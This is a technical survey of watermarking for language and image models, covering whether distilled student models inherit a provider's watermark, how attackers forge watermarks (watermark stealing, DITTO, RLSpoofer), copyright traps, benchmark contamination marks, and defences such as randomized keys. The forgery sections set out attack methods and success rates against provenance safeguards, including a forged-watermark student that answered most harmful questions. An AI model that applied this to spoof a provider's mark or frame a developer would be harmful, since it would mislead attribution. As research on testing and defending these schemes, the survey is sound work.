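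The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation. Meta's researchers gave it 5,000 mathematics problems that the student, Qwen2.5-3B, could not solve. It answered them using three watermarks (Gumbel-max, TextSeal's two-key version of Gumbel-max, and SynthID-Text), each with a window of three tokens, and also without a watermark. The researchers threw out traces that were unfinished, repetitive or wrong, as a careful copier would, and fine-tuned a separate student on each remaining set with LoRA, which works like Q-LoRA but without compressing the model.

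The students improved at mathematics about as much with a watermark as without one. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems, and the p-value for each watermark.

| Teacher's watermark | Traces kept | Student's accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | – |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | $10^{-24.8}$ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | $10^{-35.8}$ |
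| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | $10^{-13.5}$ |

Before training, the student scored 64.5%. The differences between the trained students are probably noise, since the unmarked control's score rose from 75.5% to 78.8% when the researchers trained it on 1,991 traces instead of 2,400. In a separate comparison, human readers found no noticeable difference in quality between marked and unmarked answers to everyday questions. With Gumbel-max, however, the teacher got stuck in loops more often, and fewer of its traces passed the filter.

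The researchers ran the test in reading mode with both rules against repetition, scoring 1.4 to 2.2 million distinct pairs of window and token for each watermark. For TextSeal, they also gave more weight to positions where the student was uncertain. The best of the eight weightings they tried gave a p-value of $3.7\times10^{-110}$, compared with $2.1\times10^{-84}$ for equal weights. Picking the best of eight could make the p-value too small by at most a factor of eight, which is negligible here.

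The p-value of $10^{-110}$ is harder to reconcile with the $10^{-35.8}$ in the table. Both are for TextSeal and apparently use the same weighting, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Either is far smaller than needed to rule out chance, but they differ by 74 orders of magnitude, which is a reason not to take the exact values seriously. The paper's list of p-values also omits the student of the unmarked teacher, which would have been the natural check for false positives.

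The ranking of the watermarks by signal strength depends partly on the amount of data. Gumbel-max left a stronger signal than TextSeal when the number of traces or the amount of text was equal. SynthID-Text left the weakest signal in the table, but it was still easy to detect. Students would probably inherit a weaker signal from Google's four-token version.

Above all, the testers had the students' weights and the exact traces the students had trained on, all of them marked. This is the easiest case, in which Sander and colleagues found that membership inference works even without a watermark. A provider that had identified the copier's account could come fairly close to these conditions. If it had logged all 5,000 answers and the copier kept about 2,000, $d$ would be 40%, far more than the test needs. The provider would still have to obtain the student's weights, which is easy only if the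 developer publishes them.

The students in both experiments also used essentially the same vocabulary as their teachers. A copier's model may divide words into tokens differently, and its predictions would then not match the teacher's green lists. Neither experiment tested this. *TextSeal* also reports no results for new text from the teacher, for a mixture of marked and unmarked traces, or for a student that returns only its answers.

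## 2023–2026: a watermark that students can learn can also be forged

A student that inherits a watermark writes text that carries some of it. Sander and colleagues treated this as evidence of copying, but it may also let someone without the key produce text that a detector attributes to the provider, which researchers call spoofing. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied how well students learn watermarks, partly because a developer who publishes a model's weights can't make users run watermarking software but might be able to train the watermark into the weights.

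### Learning from marked probabilities and from marked text

Gu and colleagues used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as both teacher and student, and trained the student in two ways.

In the first, the student read ordinary web text. At each position, training moved its probabilities $p$ towards the teacher's watermarked probabilities $\tilde q$ by minimizing

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tilde q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

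where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. With a green list, the student is shown directly that "coffee" has gone from 30% to 76%. This requires the teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so an ordinary customer can't do it.

In the second, the teacher generated 640,000 watermarked passages, about 164 million tokens in all, and the student trained on the text alone, which a customer can do.

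Gu and colleagues then generated 5,000 passages of 200 tokens with each student and ran the ordinary text detector on them. The table gives the median p-values, which would be about 0.5 without a watermark.

| Watermark | Window | Teacher's text | Student trained on probabilities | Student trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, $\delta=2$ | None | $6\times10^{-16}$ | $2\times10^{-17}$ | $2\times10^{-15}$ |
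| Green list, $\delta=2$ | 1 token | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $7\times10^{-9}$ | $8\times10^{-7}$ |
| Green list, $\delta=2$ | 2 tokens | $9\times10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Green list, $\delta=1$ | 1 token | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 tokens | $1\times10^{-75}$ | $2\times10^{-12}$ | $3\times10^{-17}$ |
| Gumbel-max | 3 tokens | $5\times10^{-73}$ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max | 4 tokens | $4\times10^{-72}$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |

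With no window, one green list applies everywhere, and the student reproduces the watermark about as well as the teacher's software does. Longer windows weaken the trace, as Sander and colleagues also found. The p-values for Gumbel-max with a two-token window are probably too small, because about a third of the three-token sequences in that teacher's text were repeats and the detector counted them all. The student trained on that text was just as repetitive.

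A long window seems to slow learning rather than prevent it. When Gu and colleagues increased the training data from 5 million to 164 million tokens, the trace kept getting stronger, with no sign of levelling off. For the green list with a two-token window, training on probabilities for five times as long lowered the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012. A copier who collects billions of tokens may therefore inherit watermarks that seemed unlearnable in small experiments.

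These results also help answer whether a student with a different vocabulary inherits the mark, which the distillation experiments left open. Gu and colleagues trained Pythia, a smaller model that divides words differently, on Llama 2's text. With the one-token green list, the median p-value for Pythia's text was $4\times10^{-6}$, not much weaker than the $8\times10^{-7}$ in the table. The detector split Pythia's text into Llama 2's tokens before scoring it. Reading mode scores single predicted tokens, so it would need some other conversion, which Gu and colleagues didn't try.

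Gu and colleagues also found a clear trace from a watermark that takes its random numbers from a fixed secret sequence, while Huang, Shao and Baluta had found none. The amount of watermarked data may explain the difference. Gu and colleagues trained their student models only on watermarked text, while 2 of the 30 participants in Huang, Shao and Baluta's experiment used it.

### Is an inherited trace a forgery?

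Training a model on a provider's outputs transfers the provider's watermark to that model. Since anyone can buy those outputs, the worry is that anyone can train a model whose text the provider's detector will identify as watermarked.

The outputs are cheap to buy. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) estimated in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that the 30,000 answers they used would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in early 2024.

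The argument is weaker on whether the student's text would pass as the provider's. Sander and colleagues could detect a student that picked green tokens about 25.4% of the time, instead of the 25% expected by chance. But a passage with that green rate would need nearly 190,000 tokens to reach $z=4$, a common threshold for a single text. A student can therefore carry enough of the watermark to provide evidence against its developer, even though almost nothing it writes would pass as the provider's.

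A forger, however, has no reason to dilute the marked text with other data. Gu and colleagues trained a student on undiluted text from Llama 2-Chat, marked with a one-token green list. Llama 2-Chat gave no harmful answers to a set of 200 harmful questions, but the student, which started as a less cautious model, gave harmful answers to 71% of them. Those answers had a median p-value of 0.002 and a median length of 593 tokens, which corresponds to a green rate of about 30%. At that rate, a text would need about 1,200 tokens to reach a strict threshold of $z=4$, so most of these forgeries would pass as watermarked only under a looser threshold.

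*DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the same thing with newer Llama models and a stronger green list ($\delta=3$). It set the detector's threshold at a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%. Depending on the model and the task, 19% to 90% of answers passed from students that had simply trained on marked text. With SynthID-Text, 3% to 36% passed. Some of these passes must be false alarms, though, because models with no marked training data passed 1% to 10% of the time, at least ten times the nominal rate. The same problem affects the paper's other success rates.

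So the watermark trace that a student inherits is not, on its own, a reliable way to forge the watermark. It works best when the watermark uses a short window and a strong bias, and the student was trained only on watermarked text.

### Attacks built for forging

A forger can also try to strengthen the trace or work out the watermark's pattern directly. Jovanović and colleagues worked out the pattern for several versions of the green list. They assumed that the attacker knew the type of watermark and its settings but had neither the key nor access to the detector. Their forged passages averaged about 450 tokens, and they counted a forgery as successful only if GPT-4 also rated the writing as good enough.

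Over 80% of the forgeries succeeded against the version of the watermark that its designers had recommended as most robust, with the detector set to a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. At a stricter rate of 1 in a million, 64% to 79% still succeeded. The forgeries worked equally well on harmful subjects, even though the attacker had learned the pattern from harmless answers.

The watermark in these experiments was strong ($\delta=4$), which makes the pattern easier to see. When An and colleagues ran the same attack against their own green list, only 4% to 28% of the forgeries passed at the 1-in-1,000 threshold.

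DITTO takes a student that has inherited the watermark and amplifies it, without the attacker needing to know the type of watermark. Between 51% and 97% of its green-list forgeries passed, compared with 61% to 74% of genuine marked text, so forgeries sometimes passed more often than genuine text. One of these results is doubtful, because the paper gives 85% in one table and 64% in another for what seems to be the same experiment. Against SynthID-Text, at least 80% of forged creative writing passed, but only 1% to 8% of forged book reports did, which is little better than unmarked text. When the attacker's and provider's models came from different families, 35% to 42% of forgeries passed.

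*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on a harder task, in which the forgery had to keep the meaning of a given passage. DITTO often did much worse on this task than in its own paper. Plain training on 10,000 examples succeeded 14% to 60% of the time against marks that bias the probabilities, but only 6% to 9% of the time against one distortion-free mark. The paper's own attack succeeded 29% to 62% of the time against that same mark after training on 100 examples, so the low rates for plain training don't show that distortion-free designs resist forgery.

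Success rates depend a lot on the watermark's settings and the task, and all of these researchers attacked watermarks they ran themselves on open models, not a commercial service. Even so, a provider that accuses someone based on a watermark should expect the defence to bring up forgery.

### What forgery does to an accusation

A distillation test can show that a suspect model's preference for the marked words is not due to chance, but not who wrote the text that taught the model this preference. A good forgery and a genuine output favour the same words after the same windows, so a student would learn much the same thing from either.

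Someone who wanted to frame a developer could forge a large amount of marked text and publish it where the developer collects training data. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, 700,000 marked tokens, or about 1,600 passages of the length that Jovanović and colleagues forged, left a detectable trace. Generating that much text with an open model is easy. Getting a developer to use it as 5% of a fine-tuning set is much harder, and in a large pretraining set it would be heavily diluted. It's also unclear how much of the forged mark would survive training, since the forgery papers tested forged passages and not models trained on them.

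The saboteur could publish genuine outputs instead, but the provider may have a record of those and of the account that received them. It has no record of a forged passage, which can also contain statements that the provider's model would refuse to write.

Even without a forgery, a guilty developer could claim that it collected the marked text from the web. A smaller p-value wouldn't rebut this claim, because the developer isn't attributing the watermark signal to chance.

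The provider can better rebut a claim of forgery by using its logs. If membership inference points to particular answers that the provider sent to suspicious accounts, text forged by a stranger can't explain the result. Supervised detection is therefore harder to blame on a forger than a general preference for green words, although the developer could still say that someone had published those answers.

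Forgery can do more harm when the watermark contains a customer number. Jovanović and colleagues point out that a forger could use such a watermark to incriminate a particular user. In a distillation case, that user might be an honest customer whose number turns up in a competitor's model.

Gu and colleagues concluded that watermarks should help detect machine-written text but shouldn't be used to blame a specific model for it. Their advice is about passages of text, but a distillation claim depends on the same link between a watermark key and its owner.

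### Longer windows

The obvious defence is to make the pattern harder to learn. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) argues that the source of a watermark's pseudorandom numbers, such as the preceding words, determines whether the watermark is more vulnerable to forgery or to removal. It also argues that researchers had studied the two attacks separately.

Jovanović and colleagues found that a three-token green list was harder to forge than a one-token version but easier to remove. With one attacking model, they forged the one-token version 82–96% of the time and the three-token version 54–77% of the time. An ordinary paraphrasing program removed the one-token mark from 26–38% of passages and the three-token mark from 71–92%.

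A long window is a poor tradeoff for a provider that wants to catch copiers. Students inherit so little of the watermark that the provider would lose most of its evidence and still face forgeries.

### Several keys

Providers can also switch between keys. Gu and colleagues marked half of the training text with one key and half with another. With the one-token green list, the student's median p-value rose from $8\times10^{-7}$ with a single key to 0.01 for one of the two keys and 0.03 for the other. These p-values correspond to about 4.8, 2.3 and 1.9 standard deviations, so each of the two keys left a trace roughly half as strong.

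Jovanović and colleagues' attack still succeeded 68% to 73% of the time when the provider picked one of four keys for each answer. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule that the detector accepts a text as genuine only if it finds exactly one key. A forger who trains on answers watermarked with different keys picks up several of them at once, so the detector rejects the forgeries.

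If each of $r$ keys shows up in a forged text independently with probability $p$, the chance of finding exactly one is

$$r\,p\,(1-p)^{r-1}\le\left(1-\frac1r\right)^{r-1}$$

With four keys this is at most 42%, however many answers the forger collects. On two sets of harmful questions, the success rate of forgeries made by distillation fell from 82% and 74% with one key to 6% and 1% with four. The rates were still 54% and 48% when the detector accepted any text with at least one key, so the exactly-one rule accounts for most of the drop.

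The rule missed up to 3% of genuine texts. Testing four keys also requires a stricter threshold for each, which makes edited text harder to recognize. The bound fails if the forger can sort the answers by key. An attacker with some answers labelled by key reached 65%, and one without labels reached 62% against a green list with no window. An honest user may also have combined two answers, so finding two keys doesn't prove forgery, and Aremu and colleagues recommend reporting such a text as one that "requires review".

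The cost to a distillation test is probably tolerable. If a student inherits each key's mark $1/r$ as strongly, and one key would have given a score of $z$, the combined score over all the keys is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{z}{r}=\frac{z}{\sqrt r}$$

The tester then needs about $r$ times as many tokens, so four times as many for four keys. Traces of several keys suggest that a passage is forged, but a student that trained on many of the provider's answers would be expected to show them too. This defence seems to weaken distillation tests the least of those covered here, although Aremu and colleagues tested it only on passages and images.

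### A separate key for distillation tests

A provider could use a long-window watermark to recognize its own text and a short-window watermark, with a different key, to detect student models. A forger who learned the short-window watermark could not then pass text off as the provider's.

Each token can follow only one of the two marks at full strength. If the software picks between them at random for each token, each mark's bias is halved, and each test needs about four times as many tokens. *TextSeal* recovers part of that loss for its own two keys by adding their scores. Doing this for marks with separate purposes would undo the separation, because a forgery of the easier mark would count towards the text detector's score.

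Separate keys also don't make an accusation of distillation more reliable. The watermark meant for student models has to be easy to learn, so a forger can learn it and plant it too.

### Recognizing forgeries, and signatures

A forger knows only part of the watermark's pattern, and *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reports that this leaves measurable traces in the forged text. Its tests can separate forged from genuine passages even when both have the same detector score. The tests don't change the watermark, so they don't interfere with using it to detect distillation. But the provider needs the passages themselves, and can't run the tests if a developer has trained on forged text and won't hand over the data.

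Cryptographic watermarks offer a stronger guarantee. A watermark is unforgeable in this sense if someone without the key, using any practical amount of computing, has only a negligible chance of producing a new text that passes the detector. *TANGO* (2026) describes Bileve, which embeds the bits of a digital signature in the text to expose forgeries. Aremu and colleagues caution that cryptographic designs may be less efficient or less robust than the usual ones.

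The main drawback of unforgeable watermarks for detecting distillation is that, by definition, a student's own writing can't regularly pass the detector. The student is a program without the key, so if its writing did pass regularly, it would be forging the watermark. The definition doesn't rule out a faint bias that shows up only over a million tokens, but signature bits look random to anyone without the key, so a student would probably have nothing to learn from them.

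A provider could put a signature and a learnable mark in the same text, which would let it disown any forged passages it sees. But a model trained on those passages would keep only the learnable mark, so the provider would have no signature to check.

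## 2024–2026: marking documents and benchmarks to prove they were used in training

Newspapers, authors and people who write benchmarks for AI models also want to know whether developers have trained on their text. Starting in 2024, researchers adapted watermarks for this purpose. The owner marks the text before publishing it and later tests a suspect model for the mark.

The owner of a marked document or benchmark knows which text to test for, which a provider often doesn't, but usually has far less text. A test set of 1,000 questions may contain only 35,000 to 60,000 tokens, while Sander and colleagues watermarked 14 million tokens in their 2024 experiment. The owner also doesn't know how often the text occurs in the training data, since other websites may have copied it and the developer may have deleted the copies. Finally, developers mostly use such text in pretraining, which uses billions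 or trillions of tokens, most of them only once. The marked text may be less than 0.001% of the total.

### Why the mark has to be random

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that an owner can't convincingly prove a model was trained on an article by showing that the model assigns it unusually high probability, because nobody can measure the false positive rate without retraining the model without the article. Newer articles that the model can't have seen are a poor comparison, since they cover different events. Unpublished drafts are also flawed as a comparison, because other pages repeat an article's facts and phrases once it is published, and the model may have learned from those pages instead.

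A random mark avoids the problem. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and the model gives that number a higher probability than any of 999 random numbers the newspaper never published. If the model never saw the published number, the chance of this is 1 in 1,000. In general, if $b$ of $N$ unused marks score at least as well as the published one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

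This holds no matter how the developer trained the model, because it relies only on the randomness in the owner's choice of mark. But it shows only that the model was trained on text containing the mark, which the developer may have got from someone else's copy of the article.

### Random strings and look-alike letters

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) tested two marks of this kind in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. The first is a random string of characters added to the end of every document in a collection. A website could hide it in the page's code. The tester measures the model's loss on the string, which is the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, and compares it with the loss on unused strings. A low loss means the model predicts the string well.

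The second mark swaps some letters for look-alikes, such as the Latin "a" for the Cyrillic one. Readers see no difference, but the model receives different tokens. In one example, "have" becomes four tokens instead of one. The owner can make one random set of replacements for the whole collection or a separate set for each word. Separate sets give a stronger mark.

Wei and colleagues trained small models on 100 million tokens. The loss on the published string fell quickly as they marked more documents, but changed little beyond about 200. A longer string still helped, because losses on long unused strings vary less, so the published one stands out more. Unlike random strings, look-alike letters worked less well when several owners used them, because the model learned many altered spellings and the unused marks became easier to predict too.

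More training data weakened the mark in a model with 70 million parameters, but hardly at all in one with 410 million. Wei and colleagues studied a much larger model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. The data contain many cryptographic hashes, which the researchers could treat as marks because they are random-looking strings of 32 to 128 characters. They estimate that a hash had to occur about 90 times for reliable detection. Their threshold of two standard deviations was low, and about 2% of unused strings would pass it. Some of the longest hashes reached ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences. Two others occurred many times but gave weak results because the copies were in the same document.

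### Copyright traps

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues inserted a different made-up passage into each of thousands of public-domain books, much as mapmakers sometimes added fictitious streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. The books then went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens.

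The table shows the probability, on the best of three tests, that a trap from the training data scores higher than an unused one (guessing would give 0.5).

| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Two existing methods scored 0.51 and 0.52 on books without traps, so the longest traps clearly helped. But a score of 0.748 is weak evidence about any one book, since on average a quarter of unused traps would score higher than the real one. Repeating a 100-token trap a thousand times also adds 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment. An online publisher could hide the copies from readers, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler picks up hidden text.

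The results for BLOOM are much more encouraging, probably because BLOOM is over 100 times larger than CroissantLLM and was trained on about an eighth as much text, and because its hashes were spread over more documents.

Repetition also makes traps easy to remove, even by accident, because developers routinely delete duplicates from training data. Some delete any repeated sequence of 50 tokens or more. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) therefore made each copy slightly different. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on books that each contained ten copies of a 100-token trap. Exact copies gave a score of 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each additional copy lowered the score only to 0.87, and four evenly spaced replacements are enough to evade the 50-token rule. Replacing 32 tokens gave 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. These models saw the traps in a small fine-tuning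 set, so the effect may be weaker in pretraining.

### Rephrasing test questions with a watermark

Odd strings and letters are especially unsuitable for benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Replacing letters with look-alikes lowered Llama-3 8B's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 68.9% to 44.3%. *LexiMark* (2025) marks ordinary text less conspicuously by replacing hard-to-predict words with synonyms. Other researchers use a language model to rephrase the whole text and embed a watermark in the new wording.

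Benchmark creators want such marks because a model trained on the questions gets an inflated score. In a 2025 study, Sander and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rephrase questions from MMLU and two school science benchmarks, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. They watermarked the rephrased questions using a green list with $\gamma=0.5$, a window of two tokens and, in the main tests, $\delta=4$. The model turned an unfinished sentence about what determines an object's acceleration into "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", in which 73% of the tokens were green. Llama models scored about the same on most of the rephrased questions as on the originals, although some questions no longer made sense.

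The researchers then trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, inserting all the marked questions and their answers 0, 4, 8 or 16 times. They tested the models in reading mode, scoring each combination of window and token only once. The table shows each model's benchmark gain in percentage points and the p-value for the watermark.

| Times inserted | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU (325,000 tokens) |
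|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.13$ |
| 4 | +4.3, $p=10^{-3}$ | +3.1, $p=0.06$ | +5.1, $p=2\times10^{-6}$ |
| 8 | +9.5, $p=3\times10^{-6}$ | +9.9, $p=3\times10^{-5}$ | +10.2, $p<10^{-12}$ |
| 16 | +18.2, $p<10^{-12}$ | +24.9, $p<10^{-12}$ | +23.5, $p<10^{-12}$ |

The p-value closely tracks the score inflation. Models with 1 billion, 360 million and 135 million parameters needed 4, 8 and 16 insertions respectively to gain about 6 points on MMLU, and all three then had p-values around $10^{-5}$. The test is therefore most likely to miss contamination that barely changed the score. But a small benchmark gives weaker evidence for the same gain. A p-value is not an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean, although Sander and colleagues describe it as one.

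Longer windows worked better here, unlike in the distillation experiments. On ARC-Easy, the models picked green tokens 53% of the time whether the window was zero, one or two tokens long. The benchmark was too small for short windows to recur often enough to strengthen the trace. Longer windows raised the number of distinct combinations to score from 5,000 to 47,000 and lowered the p-value from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-39}$.

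### STAMP: comparing published and private wordings

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, also rephrase documents with a green list, but they never count green tokens. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model rephrases each document several times, with a different key each time.
2. The owner picks one version at random to publish and keeps the others private.
3. The tester measures the suspect model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so it is lower for text the model finds easier to predict.
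4. For each document $i$, the tester subtracts the average perplexity of its $m$ private versions from that of the public one:

$$d_i=\text{PPL}(\text{public}_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{PPL}(\text{private}_{ij})$$

5. A paired t-test checks whether the differences are negative on average. If $\bar d$ is their mean and $s_d$ their standard deviation over $n$ documents, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n}$$

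Suppose the public versions of 1,000 questions have a perplexity 0.4 lower than the private ones on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3. Then $t$ is about $-4.2$, and the p-value is about $10^{-5}$. The test compares each question only with other wordings of itself, so differences in difficulty between questions don't hide such a small effect.

Rastogi and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia, a model with 1 billion parameters, on 6.7 billion tokens that included 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, rephrased with a watermark. Each question appeared once, and the p-values ranged from $7\times10^{-4}$ to $7\times10^{-6}$. When they rephrased the questions without a watermark, the p-values were about 20 to 200 times larger. The watermark probably helps by making the wordings more distinct and a little more surprising, which makes them easier to memorize.

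The method gave no false alarms on five models that had not seen the marked text, with p-values from 0.12 to 0.94 across six datasets. It also gave none on the contaminated model when the test used new questions marked with the same keys. Of 40 researchers who read a version of their own abstract rephrased to carry the mark, 28 found it acceptable or better, but 12 wanted changes.

In a direct comparison of STAMP with Sander and colleagues' test, the model was trained on 2 billion tokens that included each question four times. STAMP's p-values were close to zero, while the other test gave 0.61 on ARC-Challenge and 0.13 on MMLU. But the comparison used a weaker green-list watermark ($\delta=2$) than Sander and colleagues' main experiment, and their results suggest that four repetitions of a small benchmark are too few for their test. STAMP also works when the suspect model divides words into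 tokens differently, but it needs that model's token probabilities, and Rastogi and colleagues did not test it on models trained from scratch.

### TRACE: testing from answers alone

*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which lets owners of fine-tuning datasets, such as collections of medical questions and answers, test whether a model was trained on their data using only the model's answers. The owner rewrites the dataset with SynthID-Text before publishing it. To test a model, the owner asks it the dataset's questions and collects 100,000 tokens of answers. The owner then scores the 40,000 tokens at which another model is most uncertain about the next token, because a student should learn most of the watermark there.

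TRACE fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets, with three passes through the data. For Llama and Qwen models, every p-value was below $10^{-8}$, and the lowest was $2\times10^{-172}$. For Phi-3-mini, the p-values were 0.05 and 0.03 on two of the datasets. Further training on 2.9 million unmarked examples raised one Llama model's p-value from $10^{-94}$ to $10^{-36}$, so the trace can remain detectable after a good deal of later training.

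The p-values are doubtful. The researchers also tested the three models without fine-tuning them on marked data, and 6 of the 12 p-values were between 0.98 and 1.00. If the formula were right, values that high should occur only about once in 40 tests. They didn't cause false accusations, since only a low p-value counts as evidence, but they suggest that the scores of models not trained on marked data fall much further from one half than the formula allows. With another key, the same error might make the p-values too low. The published algorithm has no step for removing repeated windows, which may be part of the cause. The strongest results are probably still real, but a p-value of 0.03 or 0.05 from this test is not evidence of training.

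### What carries over to distillation

The most useful idea for a provider is to compare the mark it released with marks it never released. It could rank its real key against unused keys. It could also adapt STAMP by using unused keys to generate alternative versions of its logged answers, then checking whether the student assigns higher probability to the versions it sent.

This use of STAMP would require the student's token probabilities and a good idea of which answers the copier took. Rastogi and colleagues could still detect contamination when the model had seen only 40% of the questions. But in a provider's logs, the copier's answers might be only 0.1% of the candidates, which would make the difference too small to detect.

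Random strings and traps are much less useful to a provider. They must be repeated to work, so routine removal of duplicates may delete them, and a copier could use a simple search to find any string that recurs across thousands of answers. A text watermark is harder to remove this way because it is spread over answers that are all different.

Newspapers and benchmark authors also have less text to mark than a provider, which can mark millions of answers. They have time to read every rephrased passage and reject the bad ones, whereas a provider has to mark each answer as the model writes it.

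Sander and colleagues designed their benchmark test mainly for accidental contamination. They acknowledge that a developer who wanted to cheat could rephrase the questions or compute the training loss only on the answers, which carried no watermark. A copier who knows a provider watermarks its outputs has the same reason to rephrase them before training.

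## 2020–2026: image generators trained on marked images

An image generator can be distilled much as a chatbot can, by collecting its images and training another generator on them. An image has far more room for a hidden pattern than a paragraph does, and detectors for marked images are often close to perfect. But many image watermarks don't carry over to the output of a generator trained on marked images.

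### Fingerprints in the training images

Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, were concerned with deepfakes, not distillation. They wanted developers who publish an image generator to be able to recognize its images later, so they marked its training images and let the generator pick up the mark:

1. They train two neural networks together. The encoder $E$ hides a string $w$ of 100 bits in an image $x$, and the decoder $D$ reads it back. Training minimizes

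$$\mathbb{E}_{x,w}\Big[L_{\text{bits}}\big(w,\,D(E(x,w))\big)+\lambda\,\lVert E(x,w)-x\rVert^2\Big]$$

where the first term penalizes misread bits and the second penalizes changes to the image.

2. The developer chooses one string and hides it in every training image.
3. The developer trains the generator in the usual way.
4. To test an image, the developer runs the decoder and counts the bits that match the string.

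An unmarked image should match about 50 of the 100 bits, and the coin-toss formula gives a probability of about $2.8\times10^{-7}$ that it matches 75 or more.

Yu and colleagues trained five kinds of generative adversarial network from scratch on marked images. In such a network, a generator learns to produce images that a second network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, classifies as real. The decoder read 98% or 99% of the bits correctly from nearly all the generators' images, and 93% in the worst case. The mark did little harm to image quality.

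Whether the mark carried over to the generator depended heavily on how the bits were hidden. Two older programs, which hide data by adjusting JPEG compression, left no trace, with decoded bits right 51% and 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Yu and colleagues suspect that a generator learns patterns a neural network can detect, and that these hand-designed changes are not among them.

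### Diffusion models

Diffusion models later became the leading image generators. They start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image appears. To train one, a developer mixes noise into real images:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ ranges from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ by minimizing the squared error.

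In *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models from scratch on images marked with Yu and colleagues' method. With a 64-bit string, they recovered 99.9% of the bits from the generated images, which were only 32 or 64 pixels across. Longer strings made the images worse. They also ran the decoder at different stages of generation. Its output was no better than chance at first and became accurate as the image took shape, so they concluded that the mark lies mainly in fine detail.

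Retraining Stable Diffusion, a much larger generator, would have taken too much computation, so "A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models" instead taught it to produce a chosen image, such as a QR code, in response to the prompt "[V]". This response can identify a stolen copy of the model. But like the odd inputs planted in early classifiers, it would probably leave no mark in a student trained on the model's ordinary images.

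### From one generator to another

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. An autoencoder first compresses each image, and the diffusion model works on the compressed version, called the latent. For a 512-by-512-pixel image, the autoencoder reduces about 786,000 numbers to about 16,000.

Dubiński, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *Are Watermarks for Diffusion Models Radioactive?*, concluded that existing watermarks do not reliably pass from one diffusion model to the next. The same group then published a broader study, *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025), which tested four marks for diffusion models:

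- Recipe is the mark that Zhao, Pang and colleagues used.
- Stable Signature alters the part of the autoencoder that turns latents back into images, so that every image contains a string of bits.
- Tree-Ring puts a pattern into the noise from which generation starts. The detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate that noise.
- PRC also marks the starting noise, but with a pseudorandom code.

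They added their own watermark, WIAR, for autoregressive image generators, which represent an image as a sequence of tokens and predict the tokens in order, as a language model does. WIAR applies the green list to image tokens, an idea that *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) also uses.

All the students' new training images carried the mark. The researchers set each detector to flag 1% of unmarked images, so it should also flag about 1% of the images from a student with no trace of the mark. VAR and RAR are two families of autoregressive generator.

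| Mark | Teacher | Student | Teacher's images flagged | Student's images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Diffusion on pixels | Diffusion on pixels | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Tree-Ring | Latent diffusion | Diffusion on pixels | 100% | 80.4% |
| Tree-Ring, Stable Signature or PRC | Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| WIAR | VAR | VAR | 94–97% | 36–38% |
| WIAR | RAR | RAR | 90–94% | 29–36% |

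The student models that worked directly on pixels made images only 32 pixels across, which few people copying an image generator would want. Among the student models that made useful images, only the autoregressive ones inherited a watermark.

Even when Meintz and colleagues fine-tuned the latent diffusion models on a single marked image for 800 passes, the detectors found no watermark. In the same test, autoregressive students reproduced WIAR every time, but only when teacher and student belonged to the same family. The detection rate was 1% for a RAR student of a VAR teacher and for a VAR student of a RAR teacher.

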